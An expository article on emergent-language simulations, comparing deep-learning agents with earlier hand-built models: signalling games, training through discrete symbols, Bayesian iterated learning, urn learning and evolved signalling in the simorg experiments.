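# Languages invented by deep learning agents compared with those of earlier, hand-built simulations

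## The two kinds of simulation and the claimed difference between them

Emergent language research uses computer simulations to study how a language could arise among agents that start without one. An emergent language is a code that the agents develop among themselves, with no meanings fixed in advance. According to Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, linguists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers took up agent-based models in the 1990s because nobody recorded the beginnings of human language. With a simulation, an investigator can change one condition, rerun the whole process and compare the resulting languages.

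The simulations fall into two families. The earlier, hand-built models were systems of equations, controllers bred by artificial selection, programs that learn rules, lookup tables, and small neural networks made for one purpose. Around 2016 researchers began to use deep agents, which run on multi-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent, usually with reinforcement learning (learning from reward). Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, contrast the "simple, largely hand-crafted agents" of the earlier work with generic deep agents built from standard parts, which can communicate about photographs and produce long messages. The division is not sharp, since their own example of the earlier work, a 1998 simulation by Batali, already used recurrent neural networks that exchanged strings of characters.

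Researchers often add that the agents' design determines more of the outcome in hand-built simulations than in deep learning ones, because hand-built agents have stronger built-in biases towards some languages. If so, the structure that appears in a hand-built simulation may mostly reflect its designer's choices, and the structure that deep agents fail to develop may be what earlier designers had built in.

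### The signalling game

Much of the work in both families rests on one game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in his 1969 book *Convention*. According to *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020), Lewis wanted to defend the idea that meanings rest on convention against Quine's attack, and started from simple cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern meant the enemy was coming by land and two meant by sea. The opposite code would have worked equally well, as long as the people at both ends used it.

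*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* describes the simplest form of the game. Nature picks a state of the world. The sender observes the state and sends a signal. The receiver observes only the signal and picks an act. Each state has exactly one correct act, and both players get 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise. A sender's strategy is a function from states to signals, and a receiver's is a function from signals to acts. With N states and N signals, there are N × (N − 1) × … × 1, or N!, ways to give every state its own signal, and each has one receiver strategy that decodes it perfectly. For the lanterns, N is 2, so there are two perfect codes.

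Lewis assumed that rational players choose their strategies with common knowledge of the situation. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains that Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning. This turned the game into a simulation of origins, in which players without foresight adjust their rules according to what has worked. Once they have found a perfect code, neither can gain by changing alone, so whichever code comes first has a good chance of staying.

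In the version that deep agents play, the state is an object, such as a red circle, which the sender receives as a list of numbers. The sender sends a string of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver gets the string and a set of candidates, which includes the original object and some wrong answers called distractors, and picks one. Both agents get a reward if the pick is right. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026), a survey of about ten years of this research, calls this the referential game and distinguishes it from the reconstruction game, in which the receiver sees no candidates and must rebuild the object from the message. The number of distractors ranges from none to thousands.

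### Training through discrete symbols

Gradient descent trains a network by calculating how a small change in each weight would change the error, then adjusting every weight slightly to reduce it. This doesn't work directly for the sender when messages are made of discrete symbols. The sender's last layer scores each letter of the vocabulary, and the sender must then pick one. A slight change in the weights usually leaves that choice the same, so the slope of the error with respect to the sender's weights is zero almost everywhere, and the sender can't learn from the receiver's error. Researchers have two standard ways around this.

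The older method is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. When the speaker's network observes object x, it gives every message m a probability π(m | x). The program draws a message at random from those probabilities, plays the round, and then shifts the weights in the direction that raises log π(m | x), by an amount proportional to the reward. Messages that led to success become more likely. Toquebiau and colleagues train their speakers with this rule and a reward of 1 or 0, so a failed round changes only the listener. Because plain REINFORCE is very noisy, Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, recommend a common refinement, which is to subtract the average reward first. If a pair has been winning 60 per cent of its rounds, a win then counts as +0.4 and a loss as −0.6, so a loss makes its message less likely.

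The other method, Gumbel-softmax, adds random noise to the letter scores and passes them through a smooth function, which gives a vector close to a single chosen letter. In the "straight-through" variant, the receiver gets a discrete letter, but the learning step uses the slope of the smooth function. Of the 34 main studies that Bailey and colleagues tabulate, 16 use the straight-through variant and 11 use REINFORCE. Gumbel-softmax is more stable than REINFORCE, but Rita and colleagues consider it less realistic, because the exact error passes from receiver to sender as if their minds were connected. In a mixed arrangement, the sender learns by reinforcement and the receiver learns by ordinary supervised training, since the right answer is known after each round.

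None of these procedures contains a term for grammar. Rita and colleagues advise researchers to reward only communicative success, so that any structure in the language comes from solving the task. This leaves open what would produce the structure.

### A claim made in passing

Boldt and Mortensen (2024) write in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* that methods without deep learning usually have "strong inductive biases", which limit the languages that can emerge. Researchers who use deep agents must instead find the environmental pressures and functional advantages that shape language together with the weaker biases of deep networks.

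Boldt and Mortensen use the two-sentence passage, part of a survey of related work, to explain why their review leaves out the older simulations. They give no data for it. They name two examples of the older kind: Werner and Dyer's 1991 simulation of mating animals, and Kirby's 2000 population model, in which newcomers learn to communicate from older members. Werner and Dyer's animals are small neural networks bred by a genetic algorithm. So a "non-deep" simulation can still use neural networks, and any strong bias in Werner and Dyer's model cannot come simply from the lack of one.

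The review makes this claim only in passing, but the idea is widespread. Rita and colleagues write that neural networks can handle diverse data without predefined human priors. Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations*, describe networks as having minimal biases *specialised for language*. The qualification matters because a network may contain nothing designed for language and still be strongly biased in one direction, as their own recurrent agents were. After learning a miniature language with flexible word order, the agents increasingly put short phrases before long ones as they communicated, whether the verb came first or last. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a short opening is easier for a recurrent network to generate, though they did not inspect the network's internal states to check.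 Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, call deep networks' tendency to favour simple functions over complex ones well documented.

The two kinds of simulation also differ in much besides the learner. Toquebiau and colleagues point out that the older models typically simulated populations whose members learn from one another through repeated interaction, whereas neural studies have often used just two agents, or agents that can only speak or only listen, or agents that share internal signals during training. So when a hand-built model produces a more orderly language than a deep learning model, a stronger bias in the learner is only one possible explanation.

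### Bias and pressure, possible and likely

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some languages over others that fit its data equally well. A pressure is a feature of the task, the channel, the population or the transmission that makes some languages do better than others. In principle, an experimenter can tell them apart by changing only the learner or only the game.

A code for four objects, each red or blue and round or square, might name only the colour. If the receiver must choose between the target and one randomly chosen distractor, this code succeeds in five rounds out of six, because the distractor has the other colour two times in three and the receiver guesses correctly in half of the remaining rounds. If the receiver sees all four objects, the code succeeds half the time. The second game puts more pressure on the same learner to avoid ambiguity.

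Researchers do not always distinguish pressures from biases. Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015), in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, attribute linguistic structure to a trade-off between a pressure for compressibility, which learning imposes, and a pressure for expressivity, which communication imposes. The pressure for expressivity is a pressure in the sense above, while the pressure for compressibility is partly a bias. Transmission limits the learner to a few examples, but which languages survive depends on how the learner fills the gaps, and a learner that filled them at random would gain nothing from structure. Bailey and colleagues, in contrast, use "inductive biases" for the whole range of experimental choices that make languages more compositional, including some that are plainly pressures, such as a small vocabulary.

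*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different (2025)* separates restriction biases, which limit the solutions a learner can represent, from soft biases, which leave every solution available but favour some over others. In emergent languages, a restriction bias determines which languages are possible, and a soft bias determines which are likely. Boldt and Mortensen's wording about the range of languages that "can" emerge suggests the first kind, and their description of deep networks' biases as "weaker" suggests the second. A program that can store only general rules has a restriction bias. But a lookup table with one row per object is also a hand-built model, and it can hold any code and favours none, so its bias is weaker than a deep network's in both senses. Generalisation, or success with objects not seen in training, requires some bias, and the table fails at it because the rows for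 those objects are empty.

### Counting the codes

A count shows how much a soft bias would have to accomplish. If every object has two attributes, colour and shape, with ten values each, and a message is two letters from an alphabet of ten, there are 100 objects and 100 possible messages.

A code is unambiguous if each object has its own message. The first object can take any of 100 messages, the second any of the remaining 99, and so on, which makes 100! codes, or about 9 × 10^157. A code is compositional if the meaning of a message follows from its parts and how they are combined. The simplest way to do this is for the letter in one position to give the colour and the letter in the other to give the shape. There are 2 ways to choose the position for colour, 10! ways to assign letters to colours and 10! ways to assign letters to shapes, which makes 2 × (10!)², or about 2.6 × 10^13, codes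 of this kind. Most of the other unambiguous codes are holistic or close to it, meaning that each whole message is paired arbitrarily with an object, as if the language had a hundred unrelated words.

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) give the general formulas in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*. The middle row below is the smallest setting in which they trained agents.

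| Values per attribute, and letters | All codes | Unambiguous | Compositional by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 24 | 8 |
| 8 | 3.9 × 10^115 | 1.3 × 10^89 | 3.3 × 10^9 |
| 10 | 10^200 | 9.3 × 10^157 | 2.6 × 10^13 |

Every unambiguous code earns full reward once the receiver has learned it, so the game penalizes only ambiguity. A learner equally likely to reach any of the 100! codes would find a compositional one about once in 3.5 × 10^144 attempts. If a compositional code appears in a game of this size, something other than the reward for success selected it, either the learner's bias or some further pressure.

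A bias toward simplicity can strongly favour compositional codes, which are rare but simple. *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings (2023)* shows that a compositional code has a much shorter description than a typical one-to-one code because it reuses the same rules. In the ten-by-ten game, it takes about 45 bits to specify one of the positional codes, but about 525 to specify one of all the unambiguous codes. If a learner's preference for a code halves with every extra bit of description, this 480-bit difference almost exactly offsets the rarity of compositional codes, and they get roughly as much total weight as all the others together. Real networks need not have a bias of that strength or form, but when compositional codes are this rare, it is hard to judge by intuition whether a bias is weak or strong.

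*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning (2025)* sorts the 256 codes of the two-by-two case into 8 compositional, 16 holistic, 4 degenerate and 228 others. A bias towards simplicity alone would favour the degenerate codes, which give every object the same message. These are the simplest codes, but they are useless to a receiver. Picking out the 8 compositional codes takes both a bias towards simplicity and a pressure to tell objects apart.

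### Topographic similarity

Researchers usually judge where an emergent language falls between these groups by its topographic similarity, the correlation between distances among meanings and distances among their messages. Bailey and colleagues trace the idea to Brighton and Kirby's 2006 work on simulated language evolution, so the deep-learning literature took its main measure from the older tradition. The distance between two messages is normally the number of single-letter edits needed to turn one into the other, and the distance between two meanings can be the number of attributes that differ.

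The labels 00, 01, 10 and 11 denote the four objects in the two-by-two case, with one digit per attribute. Code A is compositional and maps 00 to aa, 01 to ab, 10 to ba and 11 to bb. Code B is the same except that it swaps the last two messages, so 10 maps to bb and 11 to ba.

| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Letters that differ, code A | Letters that differ, code B |
|---|---|---|---|
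| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 and 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 01 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Code A's distances match those of the meanings in every row, so it scores 1. For code B, each column averages 4/3. The products of the two deviations in each row sum to −2/3, and the squared deviations in each column sum to 4/3, so the correlation is −0.5. Ren and colleagues report 0.5 for a holistic code of this size, but their definition gives −0.5, so they seem to have dropped a minus sign. All 16 holistic codes score −0.5, and the average over the 24 unambiguous codes is exactly zero.

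The example also shows two faults in the measure. First, a code with a learnable rule can score badly. Code B is less arbitrary than its label suggests, because its first letter gives the first attribute, as in code A, and its second letter is a when the two attributes match and b when they differ. A receiver could learn that rule, yet code B gets the lowest score possible for a one-to-one code of this size. Second, an ambiguous code can score well. A code that sends aa for both objects whose first attribute is 0, and bb for the other two, scores +0.5 even though it omits the second attribute, so a score means little without the success rate.

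Topographic similarity has other problems with larger languages. Bailey and colleagues note that it penalises synonyms and free word order, which are common in human languages, and that two studies with photographs as objects found it a poor guide to generalisation. They still recommend using it, but they also recommend measuring generalisation and developing new versions of the metric that allow for such variation.

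## Mathematical models in which the bias is written down

A topographic similarity score describes a finished language but does not show whether its structure came from the learner's bias or from some pressure. In most simulations the bias is hard to inspect because it is implicit in a learning algorithm. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, recalls this problem from the early work on iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of an earlier one. Several kinds of network and rule-learning program had produced compositional languages, but a sceptic could still reply that each one had compositionality built in. Nobody could say exactly what assumptions were built into a given network, or how they compared with those of a given rule learner.

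Researchers met this objection with Bayesian models, in which the modeller lists every possible language and writes down the learner's preference for each one as a probability. The learner then hears some utterances and applies Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a language and d is the set of utterances the learner hears. The prior, P(h), is the probability the learner gives h before hearing anything. The likelihood, P(d | h), is the probability that a speaker of h would produce those utterances. The posterior, P(h | d), is the learner's confidence in h after hearing d. P(d) is the average likelihood over all the languages, weighted by their priors, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

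The prior expresses a learner's inductive bias as probabilities. A prior of zero is a restriction bias, because no evidence can lead the learner to adopt that language, while unequal priors above zero are a soft bias. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a language. They warn against equating it with an inborn faculty for grammar, because it combines several influences on how easily a learner arrives at a language, including limited memory, experience outside language and the biases of a general-purpose learning algorithm.

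### Why samplers return to the prior

In the simplest chain, each generation has one learner, who hears utterances from the previous learner, adopts a language and produces utterances for the next. The sequence of languages is a Markov chain, in which the probability of a learner adopting a particular language depends only on the previous learner's language. Given the probability of changing from each language to every other, one can calculate how often each will occur after any number of generations.

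Those probabilities depend on how learners use the posterior to choose a language. Griffiths and Kalish first consider samplers, who adopt each language with a probability equal to its posterior. A sampler who is 70 per cent confident in one language and 30 per cent confident in another adopts the first language 70 per cent of the time. People often behave like this in learning experiments, which psychologists call probability matching.

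The proof that such a chain settles at the prior takes only a few lines. Suppose that one generation's language is a random draw from the prior. Its utterances d then occur with probability P(d), the same quantity that stands in the denominator of Bayes' rule. The next learner adopts language i with probability

Σ P(i | d) P(d) = Σ [P(d | i) P(i) / P(d)] P(d) = P(i) Σ P(d | i) = P(i),

where each sum runs over all the sets of utterances that the learner might hear. The P(d) cancels, and the last sum is 1 because a speaker of i must produce something. The next generation's language is therefore also a random draw from the prior, and so is every later one. The theory of Markov chains supplies the rest. If every language can eventually give way to every other, and the chain does not cycle through them in a fixed rhythm, only one distribution reproduces itself in this way, and the chain approaches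 it from any starting point.

A transmission bottleneck, where a learner sees only part of the language, changes how fast a chain of samplers reaches the prior, but not where it ends up. Griffiths and Kalish also extend this convergence result to a very large population whose members learn from one another at random. There, the share of people speaking each language converges to that language's prior probability. If learners are samplers, then, the sceptic would be right, and a universal feature of language would imply an equally strong bias in the learners.

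### Two languages and one utterance

An example adapted from Griffiths and Kalish shows how much depends on the rule learners use to choose a language. A world contains only rabbits and hares, and its people have one word, "gavagai". In language L1 they say it for a rabbit and stay silent for a hare, and in L2 they do the opposite. The prior is 0.6 for L1 and 0.4 for L2. Each learner observes one speaker's response to one animal, and 5 per cent of the time the speaker mistakenly gives the response of the other language.

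If the response fits L1, the posterior for L1 is 0.57/(0.57 + 0.02), or about 0.966. If it fits L2, the posterior for L1 is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.38), or about 0.073. A sampler who learns from an L1 speaker learns L2 with probability 0.95 × 0.034 + 0.05 × 0.927, or about 0.079. A sampler who learns from an L2 speaker learns L1 with probability 0.118. In the long run, switches in the two directions balance, so L1's share is 0.118/(0.118 + 0.079), or 0.6.

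Other learners, called maximum a posteriori (MAP) learners, always adopt the language with the highest posterior. Here they follow the evidence, because a response that fits L2 leaves L1 with a posterior of only 0.073. They change language only when the speaker makes an error, which happens equally often in both directions, so the chain settles at 0.5 and no longer reflects the preference for L1.

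If speakers make errors 45 per cent of the time, L1 still has a posterior of 0.27/(0.27 + 0.22), or about 0.55, after a response that fits L2. A maximiser therefore adopts L1 whatever the speaker says, and everyone in the chain speaks it from then on. This happens whenever the error rate is above 0.4, the prior of L2.

Speakers of real languages agree about many things. If half of the animals were birds, and speakers of both languages stayed silent on seeing one, half of the observations would give a learner no information about the language. A maximiser who observed a bird would adopt L1, the language the prior favours. The table gives the long-run share of L1 speakers under several conditions, calculated from the formulas of Griffiths and Kalish.

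| Prior for L1 | Speaker slips | Cases where the languages agree | Samplers | Maximisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5% | none | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 5% | none | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 45% | none | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.51 | 5% | half | 0.51 | 0.95 |

When learners are maximisers, meaning that they always choose the language with the highest posterior probability, a prior of 0.9 can have no visible effect on the final languages, while a prior of 0.51 can lead nearly all of them to share the favoured feature. An observer who knew only the final languages could not infer the strength of the bias.

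Even for samplers, the prior describes only the long run. If the first speaker in the example uses L2, the share of L1 takes 19 generations to come within one percentage point of 0.6 when speakers slip 5 per cent of the time, and about 980 when they slip once in a thousand responses. If speakers never slip and the languages never agree, the first speaker's language lasts for ever. The language in a short chain with accurate teaching may therefore depend more on the first speaker than on the learners' prior.

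### How a slight preference grows

*Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, a 2006 conference paper by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, applies the same reasoning to regularity. In its model, a language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, which could be ways of forming a past tense. A language is fully regular if all four meanings take the same class, as they do in four of the 4⁴ = 256 possible languages.

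The learners in this model have a slight bias towards putting meanings in the same class. If a class already has n of the N meanings assigned so far, the next meaning joins it with probability (n + 10)/(N + 40). A regular language, which puts all four meanings in one class, therefore has a prior probability of 10/40 × 11/41 × 12/42 × 13/43, or about 0.0058. A language that puts each meaning in a different class has a prior probability of 10/40 × 10/41 × 10/42 × 10/43, or about 0.0034. A regular language is thus only 1.7 times as probable as one of these, and the four regular languages together account for about 2 per cent of the prior.

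Samplers would speak a regular language about 2 per cent of the time. Dowman and colleagues calculated the outcome for maximisers, assuming that speakers choose a wrong class 5 per cent of the time. The combined share of the regular languages was 58 per cent when each learner heard ten examples, 70 per cent with six and 84 per cent with three. A learner who hears only three examples must guess the rest, and a maximiser always guesses in the direction of the bias. A regular pattern also survives if the learner hears any instance of it, whereas an exception survives only if the learner hears that exception. In a further simulation, some meanings came up more often than others, and these were more often irregular, as the most frequent English verbs are.

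Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) concluded that cultural transmission can prevent natural selection from acting on the strength of a bias, since a gene that strengthens the bias doesn't change the language people speak. The table uses figures from Smith and Kirby (2008), *Natural selection for communication favours the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, to show the share of one particular regular language when there are three meanings and three classes and each learner hears three examples.

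| Bias towards regularity | Prior | Samplers | Maximisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Weak | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.250 |
| Strong | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.250 |

This model has three regular languages, so together they make up three quarters of the maximisers' chain under either bias. They have no advantage without a bias, so transmission only magnifies an existing preference.

Learners who always choose the most probable language (maximisers) can also magnify a preference for non-compositional languages. Griffiths and Kalish simulated a world of four objects with two binary attributes, and four possible messages. Their learners considered four compositional languages and 256 "holistic" ones, one for every possible mapping from objects to messages. When the two groups had equal priors, each compositional language was 64 times as probable as each holistic one, and maximisers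 who heard one or two utterances spoke only compositional languages. Holistic languages began to appear, for short spells, when learners heard three utterances and speakers made errors 5 per cent of the time. When the compositional group had a prior of only 0.01, each compositional language was less probable than each holistic one, and maximisers never adopted a compositional language. Samplers, who choose languages at random according to their probability, adopted the compositional languages in proportion to their prior in both cases.

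It therefore matters whether people and networks are more like samplers or maximisers. Smith and Kirby found that natural selection would favour maximisers if the learners who prosper are those who arrive at the same language as their peers. A biased maximiser placed among strongly biased samplers agreed with them 1.39 times as often as they agreed with one another. However, this measure of success counts only agreement, so a language that used one form for everything would score very well.

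Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret gradient descent in neural networks as a search for the hypothesis with the highest posterior. On that reading, deep agents are closer to maximisers, and a weak bias in them could have as much effect over generations as a strong one. The reading is only approximate, because real training starts from random weights and often stops before it reaches the best solution. Still, it weakens the argument that deep networks' languages owe less to bias because the networks have weaker biases.

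More recent Bayesian work reaches a similar conclusion. Keur (2026), in *How Cultural Transmission and Individual Learning Shape the Emergence of Compositionality*, simulated agents who prefer languages with short descriptions and must also make themselves understood. When agents learned from several teachers, even a fairly weak bias towards simplicity could lead them to prefer compositional languages. Population size and who interacted with whom seemed to make no difference, though Keur suspects that the learners' input varied too little to reveal an effect.

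### What there is to talk about

In Griffiths and Kalish's proof, the world has no influence on the outcome. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, traced this to the proof's assumption that a language specifies what people say about an object but implies nothing about which objects exist. Seeing the objects therefore teaches a learner nothing about the language.

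Perfors and Navarro dropped the assumption. A learner who notices that the things around fall into two clusters may reasonably expect the language to have words for those clusters. If x is the set of objects that a learner encounters, and Q(x) is the probability that the world supplies it, a chain of samplers then settles at approximately

Σ P(h | x) Q(x),

the average confidence that learners would have in language h after seeing the objects and before hearing a word. The approximation requires each learner's objects to be a fair sample of the world. If learners see no objects, the formula gives the prior again.

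For example, suppose L1 sorts objects by size and has a prior of 0.6, while L2 sorts them by colour and has a prior of 0.4. If the objects that everyone sees are three times as probable under L2 as under L1, the chain settles on L2 with probability 1.2/(1.2 + 0.6), or two thirds, even though the prior favours L1.

Perfors and Navarro also ran chains of human learners, who named 36 squares in six sizes and six shades from black to white. In one condition the sizes fell into a small group and a large group, in another the shades fell into a dark group and a light group, and in a control condition both varied evenly. The first person in each chain learned random three-letter words. Each person studied half of the squares and then named all 36, and those names became the next person's language. After 20 people, the words mostly separated small squares from large ones in the size condition and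 dark squares from light ones in the colour condition. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the expected division and 0 means chance, the two conditions scored 0.70 on their own divisions and under 0.1 on each other's, and the control languages matched neither division.

Each condition had only two chains. A gap between small and large squares may also make the difference in size easier to see and remember, so the result better supports the claim that the structure of the world shapes language than this account of how learners reason. Perfors and Navarro published a fuller version in 2014 under a more cautious title, *Language evolution can be shaped by the structure of the world*.

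In *Language's place in nature*, Stumpf describes a model with two nouns, "lion" and "zebra", and two verbs, "run" and "sleep". These combine into four events, which four separate words could describe just as well, without speakers having to remember which words are nouns. With three nouns and three verbs, six words cover nine events. Grammar can therefore evolve only when there are more events than nouns and verbs needed to describe them.

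*The evolution of syntactic communication* (Nowak, Plotkin and Jansen, 2000) added the spread of words through a population, treating a word rather like an infection. A word's reproductive ratio, R, is the average number of people who learn it from one speaker when nobody else knows it. If a share x of the population knows the word, new learners appear at the rate R × x × (1 − x) and speakers who know it die at the rate x. The two rates balance at x = 1 − 1/R, so the word survives only if R is greater than 1.

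A word for a whole event is used only when people discuss that event, whereas a noun is used in every sentence about its object. Suppose each speaker passes on 100 utterances, each utterance has a 0.4 chance of teaching a word it contains, and five nouns and ten verbs combine to describe 50 equally common events. A word for one event occurs twice in 100 utterances, so its R is 0.8 and it dies out. Each noun occurs 20 times and has an R of 8, and each verb occurs ten times and has an R of 4. The population can therefore keep the 15 nouns and verbs but not 50 separate words for the events. Nowak and colleagues found that selection favours syntax only once the number of messages people need passes a threshold, which would help explain why animals with few things to communicate do without it.

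This result comes from two pressures, limited exposure to each word and a world whose events share their parts, and not from any preference for grammar in the learner's mind. However, the model gives speakers the option of using nouns and verbs from the start, and it leaves out how anyone came to split an event into an object and an action.

### Learners with almost no preference

Even with a flat prior, Bayesian learners need a complete list of languages and the ability to weigh them all. The simplest learning rule for signalling games, used by Skyrms and others, needs neither. It works like drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state of the world, and each urn starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball for each act. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn and does what it indicates. Both then put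 their balls back, and if the act was right, each adds another ball of the same kind.

With two states and two signals, the pair starts by succeeding half the time. Suppose the first success comes when the sender uses signal a for state 1. The sender's urn for state 1 then holds two balls for a and one for b, so the sender will choose a in that state two times in three. The receiver's urn for a now favors state 1 by the same odds. Each success makes the same choices more likely next time, although each new ball changes the odds less as the urns fill up.

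Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to Signal* (2009) that under this rule, with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, the pair's success rate approaches 100 per cent with probability 1. This was not obvious, because there are also equilibria in which the signals carry little or no information. The rule treats the two signals alike, so each of the two perfect codes emerges half the time.

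The guarantee fails in larger games. In *Reinforcement Learning in Signaling Game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved that the players' expected success still improves on average and converges, but that it can converge to a partly ambiguous code. With three states, the sender might use signal a for both state 1 and state 2, and use b and c interchangeably for state 3. The receiver always gets state 3 right but can only guess between the other two, so the pair succeeds in two rounds out of three. Neither player can improve the code by changing alone. If the sender tries b for state 1, for example, the receiver responds with the act for state 3 and the pair earns nothing.

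The same symmetry determines how often such learners develop a structured code. Each object has its own urn, so nothing in the model represents the resemblance between a red circle and a red square. When a perfect code emerges, it is equally likely to be any of the perfect codes, so it is compositional only by chance, which almost never happens in the game with ten colours and ten shapes.

REINFORCE works on much the same principle as urn learning. The main difference is that a deep agent stores what it has learned in weights shared across objects. Adding a ball to the urn for the red circle changes nothing for the red square, but adjusting a network's weights for the circle also alters its messages for the square. If deep agents produce compositional codes more often than urns do, the shared weights are an obvious place to look for the bias.

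### Languages that are not on the list

These models give exact consequences of stated assumptions, so they are limited by those assumptions. Nearly all the Bayesian chains assume that every learner has the same prior. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the effect of mixed biases an open question. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* cites one partial answer from Navarro and colleagues, who found that the learners with the strongest biases have a disproportionate influence on a mixed chain. A real community therefore may not converge to the average prior.

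The list of possible languages is a deeper restriction. *Cumulative cultural evolution, population structure and the origin of combinatoriality* (Kirby and Tamariz, 2022) studied how languages come to build words by recombining meaningless sounds. Its agents had four meanings to express and eight permitted two-letter signals, which allows 8⁴ = 4,096 languages. Eight of these use a single signal for every meaning, and 48 reuse letters across the four signals as fully as possible, as in "ac, ad, bc, bd". The prior favoured languages with shorter descriptions, which ranked the one-signal languages first and the recombining ones second. Under this prior and a need to avoid ambiguity, the agents' languages moved towards the 48 recombining ones.

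The simulation explains why agents would prefer recombining languages to the others available. It cannot explain where recombination came from, because Kirby and Tamariz chose the eight signals so that these languages would be among the options. No agent could invent a three-letter signal or a rule for word order. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a language missing from the list has a prior of zero, and its probability stays at zero however well it fits the evidence.

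In principle the list of languages can be infinite, and Griffiths and Kalish assume finite sets only to simplify their statements. In practice the calculations soon become unmanageable. Even with 260 languages, Griffiths and Kalish had to estimate the transition probabilities by random sampling once learners heard more than four utterances. The game with ten colours and ten shapes has so many possible codes that no program could give each one a prior and check it against the data. Learners in a world of that size have to construct a language instead of choosing one from a list, so their bias lies in how they construct it, which makes it much harder to identify.

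## Simulations in which signalling evolves by selection

In another line of hand-built simulations, the agents hardly learn. An artificial genome gives each agent a fixed rule for sending and answering signals, and agents whose rules work well leave more offspring. Over thousands of births, the program copies the parents' genomes with occasional random mutations, often after splicing two of them together. Any inductive bias in such a model comes from which rules a genome can encode and which of those a few mutations can reach. The designer's choices about the world and the signals available to the agents may limit the language just as much.

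### Blind males and stationary females

Werner and Dyer's 1991 simulation, one of Boldt and Mortensen's two examples of the older work, takes place on a two-dimensional grid. Females can see nearby males and emit sounds but cannot move, while males can move and hear but are blind. Each sound is a pattern of three bits, which allows eight sounds. A small neural network controls each animal. The animal's genome sets the network's connection strengths, which are random in the first generation. A male that finds a female mates with her, so animals that communicate well have more offspring, even though Werner and Dyer did not score them for communicating.

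Werner and Dyer state in their abstract, which the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography reprints, that they built the environment to favour animals that produce and interpret meaningful signals. Mate-finding improved over the generations. According to Wagner, Reggia and colleagues (2003), in *Progress in the Simulation of Emergent Communication and Language*, the females at first used sounds only to make their presence known. Later they gave directions that amounted to "turn left" or "straight ahead", and the males followed them.

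Many codes would work equally well, as in Lewis's game, and different groups settled on different ones, which Werner and Dyer call dialects. The dialects discouraged mating between groups, presumably because a male who misreads a female's directions is unlikely to reach her. The groups became distinct subspecies that competed with one another. When Werner and Dyer put up a barrier that some animals could cross, a separate subspecies evolved and survived indefinitely despite the migrants.

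In 1994 Werner and Dyer simulated a more realistic world with several kinds of predator, hoping that food calls, mating calls and a different alarm for each predator would evolve. According to Wagner and colleagues, no signalling evolved, because the animals found a solution that did not need it. The directions given to blind males in the 1991 simulation may therefore have evolved only because those males had no better way to find a mate.

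### The simorgs and their replication

MacLennan (1990), in *Synthetic Ethology*, argued that communication among real animals in natural surroundings is too complicated to explain fully, and that researchers were more likely to find general laws by studying artificial creatures in an artificial world. MacLennan and Burghardt's creatures, the "simorgs", are simpler than Werner and Dyer's animals and have no space to move in. Noble and Cliff (1996), in *On Simulating the Evolution of Communication*, rebuilt the simorg experiment at the University of Sussex from the published descriptions, each writing a separate program to check the other's.

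Each simorg has a situation, one of eight, that no other simorg can observe. All 100 simorgs share one public space, which holds one of eight symbols at a time. On its turn, a simorg either posts a new symbol or takes one of eight actions. If the action matches the situation of the simorg that posted the current symbol, both get a point. MacLennan and Burghardt compare this to two hunters bringing down an animal that neither could kill alone.

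A simorg's genome is a lookup table with 64 entries, one for every combination of private situation and public symbol. Each entry holds one of 16 responses, so there are 16⁶⁴, or about 10⁷⁷, possible simorgs. Simorgs with random tables act half of the time, and one in eight of their actions is correct. Over the 50 turns between births, each averages 6.25 points, half from its own actions and half from others' correct responses to its symbols.

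MacLennan and Burghardt ran the same starting population under three conditions. In the first, the program blocked communication by replacing the public symbol with a random one after every turn. In the second, it left the symbols alone. In the third, it also let simorgs learn, by correcting the relevant entry in a simorg's table after a wrong action. The table shows how fast average fitness rose, in points per 10,000 births.

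| Condition | MacLennan and Burghardt, one run | Noble and Cliff, 20 runs | Noble and Cliff, random turn order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication blocked | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Communication possible | 9.72 | 14.6 | 18.6 |
| Communication and learning | 37.1 | 10.6 | 33.7 |

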